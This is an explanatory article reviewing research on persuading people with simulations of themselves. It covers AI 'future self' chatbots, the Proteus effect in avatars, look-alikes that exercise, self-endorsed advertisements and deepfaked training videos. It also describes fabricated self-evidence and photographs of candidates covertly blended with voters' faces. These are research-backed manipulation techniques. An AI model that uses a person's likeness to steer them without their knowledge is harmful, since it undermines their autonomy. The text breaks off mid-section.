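# Persuading people by showing them AI simulations of themselves

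## What is an AI simulation of yourself, and what can be made today?

A self-simulation is a generated image, voice, video or character that represents the person viewing it, listening to it or talking with it. By the late 2000s, psychologists were building self-simulations in virtual reality to test whether seeing themselves do something changes what people do afterwards. Generative AI has since made self-simulations lifelike and cheap to make, and they can now hold a conversation.

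Suppose a 22-year-old cannot decide between law school and medical school. She uploads a photograph, reads a paragraph aloud and answers some questions about the life she hopes for. Later, a figure in a lab coat appears on her screen, with a clinic behind it. It has her voice and her face, aged thirty years. "Hi, I'm you from 30 years in the future," it says, and tells her that it became a doctor and is glad. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 155 young Americans had conversations of this sort.

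### Five kinds of self-simulation

Companies now use the word "avatar" for almost any talking digital person. Psychologists use it more narrowly. For Bailenson (2012), in *Doppelgangers*, a virtual human is an avatar if a person controls it in real time and an agent if a computer does. A figure with the viewer's own face and a computer in control sits awkwardly between the two. Sorted by what the person does with them, self-simulations come in five kinds:

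- Avatar: a virtual body that a person controls and acts through, like a game character that copies the player's movements. It may resemble the player or differ from them.
- Look-alike: a figure with the person's own face that moves without them. They only watch.
- AI future self: a chatbot or talking character that plays the person at a later age, like the doctor above.
- Self-clone: a chatbot built to talk and think like its own user as they are now. A small vendor, in Ask Me Anything's *A personal AI built from your own words*, offers to make one from letters, diaries, captioned photos or an interview. It pitches the product mainly at relatives and colleagues who want to ask the person questions, but the owner can talk to it too.
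- Fabricated self-evidence: a false image, video or record that somebody presents as proof of what the person did, said or believed.

Users normally know that avatars, look-alikes, future selves and self-clones are make-believe, whereas fabricated self-evidence has to be taken as real. The same software can make both, and the difference is in how the result is presented. A generated clip of you at a party you never went to is a joke when a friend sends it as one, and false evidence when an investigator plays it to you as a recording. *The Social Impact of Deepfakes* (Hancock and Bailenson, 2021) already treated the look-alikes of virtual reality as an early form of deepfake.

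People can confuse a simulation with reality even when everyone involved is honest. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call their future selves "simulations, not prophecies" and want designers to tell users so. Yet these future selves talk in the past tense, as if recalling real events. In one stock line, the older self remembers wondering, at the user's age, whether the choice was a mistake. Children have even more trouble telling simulation from reality. Bailenson recounts an experiment in which children watched look-alikes of themselves swim with whales, and a week later more than half of the elementary-school children believed they had really done it.

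Some products label their output. Ask Me Anything marks every reply as known, inferred or unknown. Google embeds an invisible watermark in its avatar videos, so viewers can tell that AI made the clip only if they check for it.

### Building a talking future self

The user of the life-paths system must provide a pending decision with two options, answers to a written questionnaire, one photograph and one voice recording, and software supplies the rest.

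Participants begin the questionnaire by entering their decision in the blanks of "Should I... A or B?" and indicating which way they are leaning. They then describe the work, family, money and lifestyle they would like to have in thirty years, and the philosophy of life they hope to hold. Each question comes with a sample answer.

Nano Banana, an image model from Google, ages the face in the photograph by thirty years. A program called LivePortrait turns the aged portrait into two videos, one of the face listening and one of it talking. The listening video plays by default, and the system switches to the talking video whenever the figure answers. The user also reads a standard paragraph aloud, and software from ElevenLabs uses the recording to make a copy of their voice that can speak any text.

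The researchers then give the questionnaire answers and one of the two options to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, which writes "future memories", a first-person autobiography of someone who took that option. Their template requires concrete achievements, everyday feelings and a sense of purpose. One sample line mentions 15 published papers and tenure, and another describes morning coffee on the porch with a partner.

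The model invents a good deal here. *Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a very similar system and gives the example of a participant who wrote two sentences about wanting to teach high-school biology in Boston. The resulting memory included a struggling student who went on to pass the course and a class trip to a nature preserve, neither of which was in the participant's answer. In a *Science News* column, *Struggling with a hard life choice?*, Gupta (2026) singled out what information to feed these bots as the question to settle. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also deliberately had the model show how each option could turn out well, so they did not set out to portray, for example, a doctor who wishes she had gone into law. How closely any such story matches the person's later life is a separate question.

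During the conversation, the language model drew on this invented past to answer questions, and the cloned voice spoke the answers. If the user stayed silent for 20 seconds, the system offered reassurance. Conversations lasted about 7 to 10 minutes, and the whole session took 30 to 40 minutes. For one group, the system also proposed a third option. Someone choosing between medicine and engineering who had mentioned a passion for teaching might talk to a version of themselves who was a professor of bioengineering.

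### What consumer tools can do in late 2026

An ordinary user can now make most of these parts at home. In June 2026 Google widened access to an avatar feature in its Gemini app for paying subscribers. *Google's wild Gemini tool that creates a talking, moving AI clone* (Sharma, 2026) describes the set-up, in which the user looks into the phone's camera, turns their head from side to side and reads some numbers aloud. Seconds later they have an avatar with their face and voice that can appear in videos they never recorded. Sharma could tell that the result was AI but expected most acquaintances not to notice.

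On 17 November, Google (2026) made personal avatars free in Google Vids, its video editor. Users create one from a selfie and a voice recording. Google had announced the free version at the start of the month and postponed it a day later without explanation, McNeal reported in *Google Vids now lets you create a personal avatar at no cost* (2026). Users can also create a custom figure from a photo alone, according to Mehta's *Creating your own avatar in Google Vids just got a lot easier* (2026).

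Google limits personal avatars to the account holder's own likeness. Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar* requires the account owner to make the recordings and bars minors from doing so. Users can delete the recordings at any time, but this does not delete videos they have already made. Since late October, however, Gemini users have been able to lend their likeness to friends, who can then generate images and videos of them, as Priyadarshini reported in *Google makes Gemini's AI avatars social* (2026). The person who writes a look-alike's script may therefore not be the person it depicts.

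Google's tools produce finished clips, while services such as LiveAvatar, from the video company HeyGen, allow live conversation. LiveAvatar needs two minutes of footage and a separate recording in which the person consents. It then creates a figure that listens, answers through a language model and moves its lips in time with a cloned voice. It can also work from a single image, but the customer then has to supply a voice. For scripted videos, HeyGen's *Custom Avatar Maker* needs only 15 seconds of footage, plus the consent video.

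Voices are just as easy to copy. ElevenLabs can make an instant clone from about a minute of speech, according to Limebear's *Instant vs. Professional Voice Cloning*. A professional clone, which the company describes as virtually indistinguishable from the speaker, requires 30 minutes to three hours of recordings and several hours of processing.

Hobbyists can now assemble the laboratory pipeline themselves. LiveAvatar accepts a single image and an external voice and language model, so a customer could combine an aged portrait, a one-minute voice clone and a model given their hopes for the future. Live figures have also become convincing. On 9 November the Seattle company Nuance Labs unveiled Emma, a conversational video character with the licensed likeness of the actress Courtney Goffney. Skinner reports in *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral* that strangers have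 since recognised Goffney in public, and that she has tried talking with Emma herself.

### Why one's own likeness might persuade

Self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem set out around 1970, holds that people infer their own attitudes partly from what they see themselves do, much as an outsider would. For example, someone who reaches for a second sandwich concludes that they were hungrier than they had thought. Applying the theory to simulations is a stretch, because Bem was writing about things people had really done. Someone who watches a look-alike of themselves running has not run, and only experiments can settle whether they would treat the run as their own and conclude that they are the running type.

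Another explanation is identification with a model, meaning anyone whose behaviour other people watch and copy. People copy a model more readily when they see it as similar to themselves, and no model is more similar than their own double. Seeing their double succeed may also raise their self-efficacy, the belief that they can do the same thing.

Bailenson mentions another possibility, the self-referencing effect, in which messages that connect with a person's identity tend to work better than generic ones. A letter that mentions your name and job might produce this effect without showing your face.

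The explanations predict different results when the simulation shows a stranger. If people learn about themselves from their own behavior, watching a stranger run should teach them nothing about themselves. If they copy people they identify with, a stranger of their own age and sex should produce part of the effect. And if the effect comes from personal relevance, a well-targeted paragraph of text could work as well as any simulated figure.

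### Reading the experiments

Poonsiriwong and colleagues used chance to assign 192 people to a control group or to one of four groups that met one, two or three future selves. With enough participants, random assignment spreads indecisive and suggestible people fairly evenly across the groups. A difference between the groups at the end then comes from either the treatment or chance.

Among people who met a future self for each of their two options, 13 of 38 changed their preferred choice, compared with 4 of 37 in the control group. The researchers report a p-value of 0.015 for this difference. This means that if the future selves had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about 15 times in 1,000. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A study that measures many outcomes will sometimes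 get a p-value below 0.05 by luck, which is why Albrecht and colleagues adjusted their figures for the number of comparisons they made.

Effect size, by contrast, is how big the difference is. It can be a plain gap, here 23 percentage points. For questionnaire scores, researchers often divide the gap between two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary, and call the result d. At a d of 0.2, usually considered small, the average treated person scores higher than about 58% of the control group; at 0.5, it's about 69%. Even a trivial effect can be significant in a huge study, but a small study tends to reach significance only when the measured effect is large, so striking results from a few dozen people often shrink when somebody repeats the study.

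### The same message from a stranger, or in plain text

None of these statistics can show which part of a treatment worked. A study can show that the self-likeness (the face, voice, manner or life story in which people recognise themselves) made the difference only if it includes a comparison group that got the same message from a stranger's face or from plain text.

Bailenson describes an experiment in which some adults wore a headset and watched their own look-alike exercise. Others watched somebody else's look-alike exercise, or their own standing still. People who saw themselves exercising were more confident afterward that they could exercise than people in either of the other groups, so neither the exercise message nor seeing their own face can explain the result by itself.

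The control participants in the life-paths experiment met no simulated figure. They thought the decision over in their usual way and clicked a button when they were ready to move on. If people who met a future self changed their minds more often, the cause could be the face or the voice, but it could equally be several minutes of talking about the decision with a fluent language model that had read their goals. A fair comparison group would have met a career adviser who had a stranger's face but the same information, and who made the same case.

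Albrecht and colleagues assigned 92 people to a text chat, a voice, a talking figure or a control. People in the text group also saw an aged portrait of themselves beside the chat, and the character they wrote to had a life story based on their own answers. The control group heard a stock voice and saw a neutral face, without the personalisation that the other three versions shared. The study can therefore show whether a moving face adds anything to a still one, but not whether seeing one's own face adds anything to the words.

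A likeness doesn't necessarily help. Hancock and Bailenson describe a study in which seeing a talking head with their own face lowered participants' emotional trust in AI, apparently because the software left flaws around the eyes that made it look eerie. They also note that older look-alike experiments used rather cartoonish figures, and they expect video indistinguishable from a real recording to affect people in new ways.

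## Does inhabiting an altered avatar change how people behave?

Avatar experiments are a good starting point for separating the effect of a likeness from the effect of a message, because most of them contain no message. A participant puts on a headset, looks into a virtual mirror and sees a body that is taller or better looking than their own, or one that looks like Albert Einstein. The researchers don't ask participants to act differently, but participants often do, in ways that fit the new body. Psychologists call this tendency the Proteus effect, after a Greek sea god who could change his shape.

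### The original experiments

Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson of Stanford University introduced the Proteus effect in 2007 with two experiments, which Martin Coesel, Biancardi and Buisine (2024) describe in *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*. In the first, participants received an attractive, neutral or unattractive avatar and looked at it in a virtual mirror for about a minute. They then met someone in the virtual room who was working for the researchers. Participants with attractive avatars came closer to this person and revealed more about themselves than participants with less attractive avatars did.

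In the second experiment, on height and bargaining, 50 undergraduates played the Ultimatum Game with a confederate. Their avatars were shorter than the confederate's, taller, or the same height. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, here an imaginary $100. If the other player accepts, both get their shares, and if not, neither gets anything. Participants proposed the split in the first and third rounds. In the fourth and last round, the confederate proposed a split of $75 for the confederate and $25 for the participant.

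Huber and Gajos (2020), who later ran a version of this experiment online, reprint the original figures in *Conducting online virtual environment experiments with uncompensated, unsupervised samples*. In the first round, participants with tall avatars and those with short avatars both proposed to keep about $55. By the third round, the tall group proposed to keep $61 on average and the short group $52. In the last round, 72% of the short group accepted the bad offer, compared with 38% of the tall group.

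The confederates did not know which participants had attractive or tall avatars. They saw every participant with a neutral face in the first experiment and at the same height as themselves in the second, so they had no reason to be friendlier to participants with attractive avatars or to give way to those with tall ones.

However, the study split 50 people into three groups of about 17, so the gap in accepting the bad offer reflects the decisions of about six people. The third-round difference has an effect size (d) of 1.23, which is suspiciously large for such a small study.

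### How large is the effect?

Martin Coesel and colleagues survey many of the dozens of experiments that followed. People who inhabited an Einstein avatar did better on a thinking task than people who inhabited an ordinary one. Engineers looking for new uses of a technology in public transport had more technology-centred ideas when their avatars looked like inventors, and more user-centred ideas when their avatars looked like passengers. Cyclists with unathletic avatars had higher heart rates than cyclists with athletic ones.

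The first meta-analysis of the Proteus effect, published in 2019, pooled the results of 46 experiments. It found an average correlation (r) of 0.24 between the avatar people were assigned and how they behaved, or between 0.22 and 0.26 depending on which experiments the researchers included. A correlation of 0 would mean that behaviour didn't follow the avatar at all, and 1 that it followed perfectly. The 0.24 is easy to mistake for a d, another measure of effect size, on which it would count as small.

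An r of 0.24 corresponds to a d of about 0.5. If height had an average-sized effect on bargaining, a typical player with a tall avatar would bargain harder than about 69% of players with short ones. But the choice of avatar would account for only about 6% of the variation in how players bargained.

The average effect could be too high if researchers published their successes but not their failures. The meta-analysts sent 28 emails asking earlier studies' first authors for unpublished results, and got 10 replies and four papers. They also found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects, with a correlation of −0.56 between sample size and effect. One would expect this if small studies were published only when their results were striking. Another possible explanation is that the studies with the most convincing virtual reality equipment may have been able to afford the fewest participants.

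A standard correction for this pattern lowered the average r from 0.24 to 0.18, or a d just under 0.4. The team also calculated that it would take 31 missing studies with zero effect to bring r down to 0.15. So publication bias probably inflates the Proteus effect but is unlikely to account for all of it. It is much less clear whether the effect lasts, because only five of the 46 experiments measured people's behavior after they left the avatar.

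In *Five canonical findings from 30 years of psychological experimentation in virtual reality* (2025), Bailenson, DeVeaux and colleagues list the influence of self-avatars as one of the five. They drew up the list from their own experience, looked for meta-analyses to support it and consulted 11 established researchers in the field. They also cite a second meta-analysis, by Beyea and colleagues, which found a stronger Proteus effect in immersive virtual reality than on flat screens. Bailenson co-discovered the effect, and the paper's discussion of avatars mentions none of the several failed attempts to reproduce it.

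### Attempts to reproduce it

*Examining the Proteus effect in the Context of Healthy Food Choices* (van der Waal, Janssen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people given an overweight avatar shop less healthily, as they would if they acted out the stereotypes attached to their avatars. It found no such Proteus effect in three experiments in a virtual supermarket, which participants visited without a headset. In the second experiment, participants who saw their overweight avatar from the outside, instead of through its eyes, said they intended to eat more healthily. The researchers wondered whether the avatar had frightened people, so in the third experiment they added a message about the health risks of obesity, but it changed neither people's intentions nor their food choices.

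The lack of a headset may help explain why the effect didn't appear, given what Beyea and colleagues found, but it can't explain a result in the opposite direction.

Huber and Gajos had more success with the bargaining experiment. They recruited 1,334 unpaid volunteers from 57 countries through a website that offered feedback on their negotiating skills. In both the first and third rounds, volunteers whose avatars were taller than their opponent's proposed to keep $68 on average, while those with shorter avatars proposed to keep $63. Both differences were statistically significant. The taller group was also a little less likely to accept the unfair offer (19% against 24%), but chance could easily explain that gap.

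Huber and Gajos found a smaller effect than the original study. They report a d of 0.34 for the third-round split, compared with 1.23 in the original, but their test statistics imply a d of only around 0.1. Some of the difference may come from their simpler set-up, in which the opponent was a computer program and most volunteers used a desktop computer.

The volunteers also had no visible avatar of their own. Huber and Gajos made the opponent bigger or smaller and left people to infer their own height. Someone who drives a hard bargain with a tiny opponent may feel tall, or may think the opponent looks easy to intimidate. The original experiment has a milder version of this problem, because people there also judged their height by comparing themselves with the person across from them.

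In another influential experiment, Banakou and colleagues (2013) gave adults the virtual body of a four-year-old. The participants overestimated the size of objects and were quicker to associate themselves with childlike attributes in a word-sorting test. Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson (2024), in *A registered replication study on body-ownership, perceptions, and attitudes*, call the evidence uncertain because the original study had too few participants, used unvalidated questionnaires and did nothing to rule out participants guessing what the researchers wanted. They plan to repeat part of it with enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Their paper is a registered protocol, which commits them to a method before they collect data, so it contains no results. Until the replication is done, the original finding shouldn't carry much weight.

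### Why would an avatar change its user?

Yee and Bailenson explained their results with Bem's self-perception theory. On this account, a person who sees their tall avatar in the mirror would conclude that they must be confident. Martin Coesel and colleagues object that the theory is about behaviour, and being tall is not a behaviour. They add that Bem meant his theory for people whose inner feelings are weak or ambiguous, and that researchers have yet to check whether this is true of people in avatars.

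In a study by Buisine and Guegan, creative-looking avatars made people more creative in a brainstorming task. Participants rated those avatars as more creative, but the ratings did not account for the improvement. If people had been reasoning "I look creative, so I must be", the ratings should have helped explain it, unless the reasoning was unconscious.

In 2009 Peña and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, priming, in which seeing something brings related ideas to mind and those ideas influence behaviour. They found that players given avatars in black cloaks had more aggressive intentions than players given avatars in white ones. If priming is the whole explanation, seeing a black cloak on someone else's avatar should have the same effect as seeing it on your own.

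Yee and Bailenson tested this the same year. Some participants saw an attractive or unattractive avatar in a mirror, and it moved as they did. Others watched a video of the avatar moving. Everyone then chose potential dating partners from photographs. In the mirror group, people with attractive avatars chose more attractive partners than people with unattractive ones. In the video group, the avatar's looks made no difference. This is the best evidence that controlling an avatar affects behavior beyond the effect of seeing it. It also gives some reason to doubt that results from avatars carry over to look-alikes, which people watch but don't control.

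Several studies have found that the effect grows with the feeling that the virtual body is one's own, but several others have not. Dupraz and colleagues tested this directly in 2024 and found that the strength of that feeling made no difference.

Participants may instead be guessing what the researchers hope to find and acting accordingly. Psychologists call the cues that reveal a hypothesis demand characteristics, and a very tall avatar followed by a bargaining game is a strong cue. Forster, Karimpur and Fiehler (2022) devised a way to check for this problem in *Demand characteristics challenge effects in embodiment and presence*. They showed people online a video of somebody else kicking soap bubbles in virtual reality, asked what they would expect to feel, and compared their answers with those of people who had done it. The same method could be used to study the Proteus effect. If people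 who have never put on the headset can predict that tall players will ask for more money, the players may only be doing what they think the experiment calls for. Changes in heart rate would be harder to explain this way, since people can't easily adjust their heart rates to please a researcher.

Yee and Bailenson also suspected that virtual reality weakens people's sense of their own identity, much as a crowd or a uniform can, so that they follow whatever norms the avatar suggests. Martin Coesel and colleagues favour this account and combine it with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting in a way that doesn't match how one looks. They acknowledge that both ideas remain untested in avatar research. One test would be to remind people who they are while they are using the avatar and see whether its influence fades.

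These accounts differ on what should happen when an avatar has its user's own face. The likeness should weaken the effect if avatars work because people lose sight of themselves, but strengthen it if they work because people take the avatar to be themselves.

Some researchers have found that people who inhabit a black avatar show less racial bias afterwards, while others have found that they act out racial stereotypes. Martin Coesel and colleagues suggest that the instructions explain the difference, because the studies that found less bias often ask participants to imagine the other person's life. That may be right, but a theory that fits both outcomes doesn't help much in predicting how a new avatar will affect people.

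### Altered bodies and exact likenesses

Most Proteus experiments compare one borrowed body with another, such as a tall one with a short one. They say little about what happens when the body is an accurate copy of its user. Fiedler, Merz and colleagues made that comparison in 2026, in *Am I Still Me?*

Researchers photographed each participant with 97 cameras at once and built a photorealistic avatar from the pictures. Participants first did tasks in a real laboratory with a real mirror. They waved, circled their arms and walked to the right answer in an easy quiz. They then repeated the tasks in a virtual copy of the room, once as themselves, once as a stranger of the same gender and once as a stranger of the opposite gender, in varying order. The researchers analysed results from 35 people.

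On a seven-point scale, participants rated their sense of owning the body at 4.8 on average in their own avatar, compared with 2.6 in the same-gender stranger, 2.2 in the opposite-gender stranger, and 6.7 for their physical body. They also identified far more with their own avatar than with the strangers' bodies, but found it slightly eerier.

Fiedler and colleagues then asked people whether the avatar had changed how they behaved, using a Proteus questionnaire they wrote for the study. The average answers were close to 3 out of 7 for all three avatars and did not differ significantly. Such a questionnaire could easily miss a real effect, since people don't always notice when their behaviour changes.

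The researchers therefore also measured movement. They trained a program to recognise people by how they move their head and hands, and tested it on 14 participants who were not in the training data. Using each person's session in their own likeness as a reference, the program identified which of the 14 had produced a given stretch of movement. It was wrong 12.8% of the time when participants had their own likeness, 27.1% when they had the body of a same-gender stranger, and 26.7% when they had that of an opposite-gender stranger. Guessing would be wrong about 93% of the time, so people remained quite recognisable in a stranger's body, but less so than in their own.

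The error rate measures how far someone's movement departs from their own reference pattern, but it doesn't identify what changed, as Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge. It would rise if a man strutted because his avatar was muscular, or if he moved stiffly because his eyes were at an unfamiliar height. The second explanation is possible because the strangers' bodies did differ in height from their users. The tasks also gave people no particular stereotype to act out, since an easy quiz can't be answered in an especially masculine way.

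The 12.8% baseline may also exaggerate the avatar's effect, because it compares a session with itself. People may move a little differently after taking the headset off and starting again, and only a second session in their own likeness could have shown how much of the increase came from restarting. Fiedler and colleagues report no significance test for the error rates. Their figures also suggest that entering virtual reality has a larger effect than which body people have there. With the physical session as the reference, the error rate rose from 21% to 52.3% when people put on the headset and saw their own likeness.

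With those reservations, the results suggest that an exact likeness makes people feel at home in an avatar and that a stranger's body changes how they move. Fiedler and colleagues similarly recommend realistic, self-similar avatars when designers want users to keep feeling like themselves, and suggest giving avatars specific traits relevant to the task when they want to change behaviour. The Proteus effect is therefore mainly evidence about altered bodies, and its average of 0.24 does not measure how persuasive a faithful copy of a person is.

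An avatar's resemblance to its user can still make a difference. Fiedler and colleagues cite an experiment by Gorisse and colleagues in which people acted more protectively in avatars that resembled them and took more risks in robotic ones. In another experiment, by Aymerich-Franch, Kizilcec and Bailenson, people were more anxious about speaking in public when their avatar looked like them. In both experiments, people seem to have behaved as if they had more at stake when the avatar resembled them, without taking on any new trait.

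A personal connection to an altered avatar may also strengthen its influence. In *Investigating the Impact of Customized Avatars and the Proteus Effect*, Kocur, Kloss and colleagues (2025) let people design avatars in an editor and then had them hold weights. People felt less exertion in customised avatars. Athletic avatars also lowered their heart rate, but only when they had customised them. This fits the idea that people have to see an avatar as their own before its traits affect them. However, a customised avatar may not resemble its user, since people can use an editor to make somebody they would rather be.

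In 2013 Fox, Bailenson and Tricase gave women avatars in sexualised or modest clothing, some with the participant's own face and some with a stranger's. Women in the sexualised bodies reported more self-objectification, or thinking of oneself as a body to be looked at. Women who saw their own face, particularly on a sexualised body, also agreed more with myths about rape, such as the idea that victims bring it on themselves. This is a single experiment, but the likeness seems to have strengthened the altered body's influence, and the women's attitudes shifted although nobody had tried to persuade them.

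## Does watching a look-alike of yourself change what you do or buy?

Yee and Bailenson's mirror experiment gives some reason to expect look-alikes to have little effect, because people watch them but don't control them. However, the avatars in the experiment weren't copies of their users.

The best-known experiments with real look-alikes are about exercise. Fox and Bailenson (2009) ran three of them with students at a US West Coast university and reported them in *Virtual Self-Modeling*. Two compared the student's own face with a stranger's.

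### Watching yourself exercise

The researchers photographed the students for what seemed to be an unrelated study and invited them to the laboratory about six weeks later. Software used the photographs to make a three-dimensional head of each student, which the researchers put on a generic male or female body. Each student wore a headset and saw their own figure standing in front of them.

In one experiment, 63 students lifted two-pound weights. Some saw their look-alike get thinner with every repetition and fatter whenever they stood still. Others saw a look-alike that never changed, or an empty room. After a compulsory session, they could continue or stop. Students with the changing look-alike did an average of 16 further repetitions, those with the unchanging one did fewer than two, and those who saw the empty room did fewer than one. So seeing their own face was not enough to make students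 keep exercising. But the experiment didn't test whether watching a stranger lose weight had the same effect, so perhaps any shrinking body would have worked.

Fox and Bailenson therefore had another 53 students march on the spot. About half saw their own face on the figure, and the rest saw a stranger of the same sex and roughly the same age. In the voluntary part, students who saw themselves did 62 repetitions on average, compared with 28 for those who saw a stranger. For some students the figure slimmed as they exercised, and for others it fattened as they rested, but this made no detectable difference.

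In the last experiment, 73 students did no exercise in the laboratory. They watched a figure for just over five minutes while memorising numbers that flashed on its chest, a task meant to keep their eyes on it and hide the study's purpose. A day later, they completed a survey about what they had done since. Those who had seen themselves running on a treadmill reported an average of 142 minutes of exercise, compared with 67 for those who had seen a stranger running and 62 for those who had seen themselves standing.

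The stranger had almost no effect, despite being the same sex as the viewer and about the same age. This favours explanations that depend on seeing yourself, although groups of about 25 are too small to rule out a partial effect from the stranger.

### How far to trust the exercise results

The amount of exercise varied widely among students who saw themselves. The standard deviation was 64 repetitions in the marching experiment, slightly more than the average, and 146 minutes in the treadmill experiment, also more than the average. Exercise can't fall below zero, so a few very active people must have pulled these averages up. With so few students, the results depend heavily on which group those people happened to be in, and Fox and Bailenson had not asked how much anyone usually exercised. The difference between self and stranger was roughly d = 0.7 in both experiments, and may well shrink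 in a larger study.

The treadmill result is the more fragile of the two. Fox and Bailenson sorted the survey answers into commuting (walking, climbing stairs and cycling) and exercise (workouts and intense sport), and only exercise differed between the groups. Their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.035, which would not be significant after a standard correction for testing two outcomes. The two survey items in the exercise measure were also barely related. The researchers call the results preliminary.

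The survey relied on students' own reports, and someone who has just watched themselves run may overestimate how much they exercised the next day. When asked, no student guessed the purpose of the treadmill study, which makes it less likely that they deliberately played along. The purpose was easier to guess in the other two experiments. Fox and Bailenson reply that people who do hard physical work to please a researcher have still done the work. That's a fair defence of the method as a health campaign, but it doesn't show that the likeness motivated them, because seeing their own body fatten may simply make it more obvious to students what the researcher wants.

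Students gave their own look-alikes only about 2.7 on a five-point scale of resemblance, compared with 2.0 for the stranger in the marching experiment and 1.8 for the stranger in the treadmill experiment. The generic bodies may have lowered the scores. Either a crude likeness is enough to change behavior, or something else caused the change, such as the surprise of seeing one's own photograph inside a headset.

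Bailenson wrote in 2012 that watching themselves exercise had raised participants' self-efficacy in the treadmill study, but the 2009 paper says the researchers did not examine self-efficacy. The experiments therefore can't show that people exercised more because they had become more confident.

Bailenson also describes an experiment on eating that measured behaviour directly instead of relying on people's reports. Undergraduates watched their look-alikes eat candy and gain weight, or eat carrots and lose it. They then filled in questionnaires beside a bowl of candy while the researchers secretly measured how much they ate. After seeing their look-alikes eat candy, men ate more than the comparison groups, and women ate less. Fox, who led the study, thought the scene had activated stereotypes about male and female appetites. The three exercise experiments had found no differences between men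 and women, so this explanation needs its own test. If the result is right, people don't simply imitate their look-alikes, and the same clip could lead one viewer to eat more and another to eat less.

### Your own face in an advertisement

Ahn and Bailenson (2011), in *Self-endorsing versus other-endorsing in virtual environments*, compared advertisements that showed the viewer using a product with advertisements that showed a stranger using it. In online advertisements, people liked the brand more, and said they were more likely to buy it, when they saw themselves. Photographs also worked better than text. In virtual reality, people preferred a clothing brand worn by their virtual self to one worn by others.

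According to Bailenson, researchers pasted participants' heads onto people in billboards for made-up brands, for example onto someone holding a soft drink. Participants could easily tell that the pictures were edited, but the pictures still improved their memory and opinion of the brands. Ahn and Bailenson (2014) go further in *Self-endorsed advertisements* and argue that even the slightest connection between a person and their virtual self makes a message more persuasive.

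Ahn and Bailenson attribute the benefit to the self-referencing effect, but a face is only one way to connect a message with someone's identity. In a study of 63 people, *Self-endorsing in Digital Advertisement* found that advertisements for unfamiliar brands worked better with the viewer's name and picture than with the picture alone. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from ordinary personalisation, which needs no simulation.

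Opinions about made-up and unfamiliar brands are also the easiest to influence, because people have no experience to set against the advertisement. People who like a brand may still not buy it. *How Virtual Mirrors in Advertising Influence Attitudes* found that self-endorsement and related features of virtual mirrors improved attitudes to beauty products only indirectly, through psychological traits and states, and did not raise purchase intentions. Altered pictures can also influence people by changing what they think they chose. Hellenthal, Howe and Knott (2016) found this in *It Must Be My Favorite Brand* when they swapped brands in photographs of people with their own shopping baskets.

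A likeness can also influence people who don't notice it. In 2008 Bailenson, Shanto Iyengar and colleagues published experiments in which they blended voters' faces into photographs of political candidates without the voters noticing. Participants preferred unfamiliar candidates blended with their own face to those blended with another voter's. A week before the 2004 US presidential election, the researchers did the same with photographs of George W. Bush and John Kerry. Strong partisans didn't change their preferences, but weak partisans and independents leaned towards the candidate who shared their features. In a further experiment, party and policy mattered more than facial similarity.

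A blended photograph represents the candidate, not the viewer, so it isn't a self-simulation. If the voters didn't recognise themselves, they can't have thought "that's me, so I must support him". More likely, people warm to faces that seem familiar or similar. Disclosure could therefore matter a great deal for blended candidates, even though it mattered little for pasted billboards, where viewers had already spotted the trick.

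### Deepfaked training videos

Long before deepfakes, coaches and therapists used videos that showed people performing beyond their own usual level. Making one took a lot of filming and editing, and the learner had to be able to perform at least parts of the skill. *FakeForward* (Clarke, Xu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a face swap to put the learner's face on someone who is already good at the task.

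The University of Bath's *Deepfake shows its positive face* describes a study in which participants attempted six exercises, including planks, squats and press-ups. They did each exercise once after watching a video of a fitter person and once after watching a video of a fitter person with the participant's face. The researchers chose models who resembled the participant and whose level the participant could hope to reach. People did more repetitions, or held the position longer, after watching "themselves", whichever video came first. Most also thought they had done the exercise better and enjoyed it more.

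This experiment isolates the effect of the likeness better than most, because both videos taught the same exercise and everyone watched both, so differences in fitness between people can't explain the result. However, people who watch both videos can easily tell which one the researchers favor, and may try harder after it. In a separate experiment on public speaking, people felt more confident and competent after seeing their own face on a skilled speaker, but that doesn't mean an audience would have noticed any improvement.

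A face swap can also change how people respond to someone they might envy. In *If I Were the Attractive Celebrity*, young women were more satisfied with their bodies after watching a celebrity video with their own face swapped in, and less satisfied after watching the ordinary version. The researchers think the swap turned the celebrity from a threat into an inspiration.

In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether the benefit lasts by following people who did wall-sits and crunches to exhaustion every day. In the first week, nine people watched videos with their face on a fit body of a type they had picked, ten heard encouragement in a clone of their own voice, and a control group of nine got spoken instructions. By the end of the week, the video group's gain on crunches, measured as a percentage of each person's first-day score, was 62 percentage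 points larger than the control group's. The video group was also ahead on wall-sits, but chance could explain that gap.

He and colleagues then compared video against instructions over four weeks. Of the 31 people who started, including the 18 from the first study's video and control groups, only 15 were still taking part at the end. In the last week, the video group's gain was about 31 points larger on wall-sits and 28 points larger on crunches, both statistically significant. But its lead did not clearly grow after about two weeks, and people's enjoyment peaked at the end of the first week. One participant blamed the repetitive videos for his loss of interest. Another had roughly doubled his crunches but still found the standard in the video out of reach.

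So the novelty wore off, but the people who stayed kept much of their lead. The cause of that lead is unclear, because the control group did not watch a daily video of a fit stranger. The same clips without the face swap might have worked just as well. Choosing an ideal body may also have motivated people. The scores are sensitive to a weak start, since someone who goes from five crunches to ten has improved by 100%.

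### Advice in your own voice

The voice group did much worse. It did better than the control group on crunches and worse on wall-sits, but neither difference was statistically significant. Several people told He and colleagues that the cloned voice sounded funny or distracting, and some thought it didn't sound like them. People hear themselves partly through the bones of the skull, which makes their voice seem warmer and lower than it does in a recording, so even a perfect clone can sound wrong to the person it copies.

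Crunches may be a bad place to test a voice, because a pep talk can't show how to do them the way a video can. In *Leveraging AI-Generated Emotional Self-Voice to Nudge People towards their Ideal Selves*, Fang and colleagues (2024) chose a more suitable task. They asked 60 people to describe a goal they had failed to reach and a habit they were struggling to form, and to list five adjectives for the person they would like to be in that situation. One group imagined what this ideal self would tell them. Another read a reply written by a language model, and the last group read the reply and heard it in their own cloned voice.

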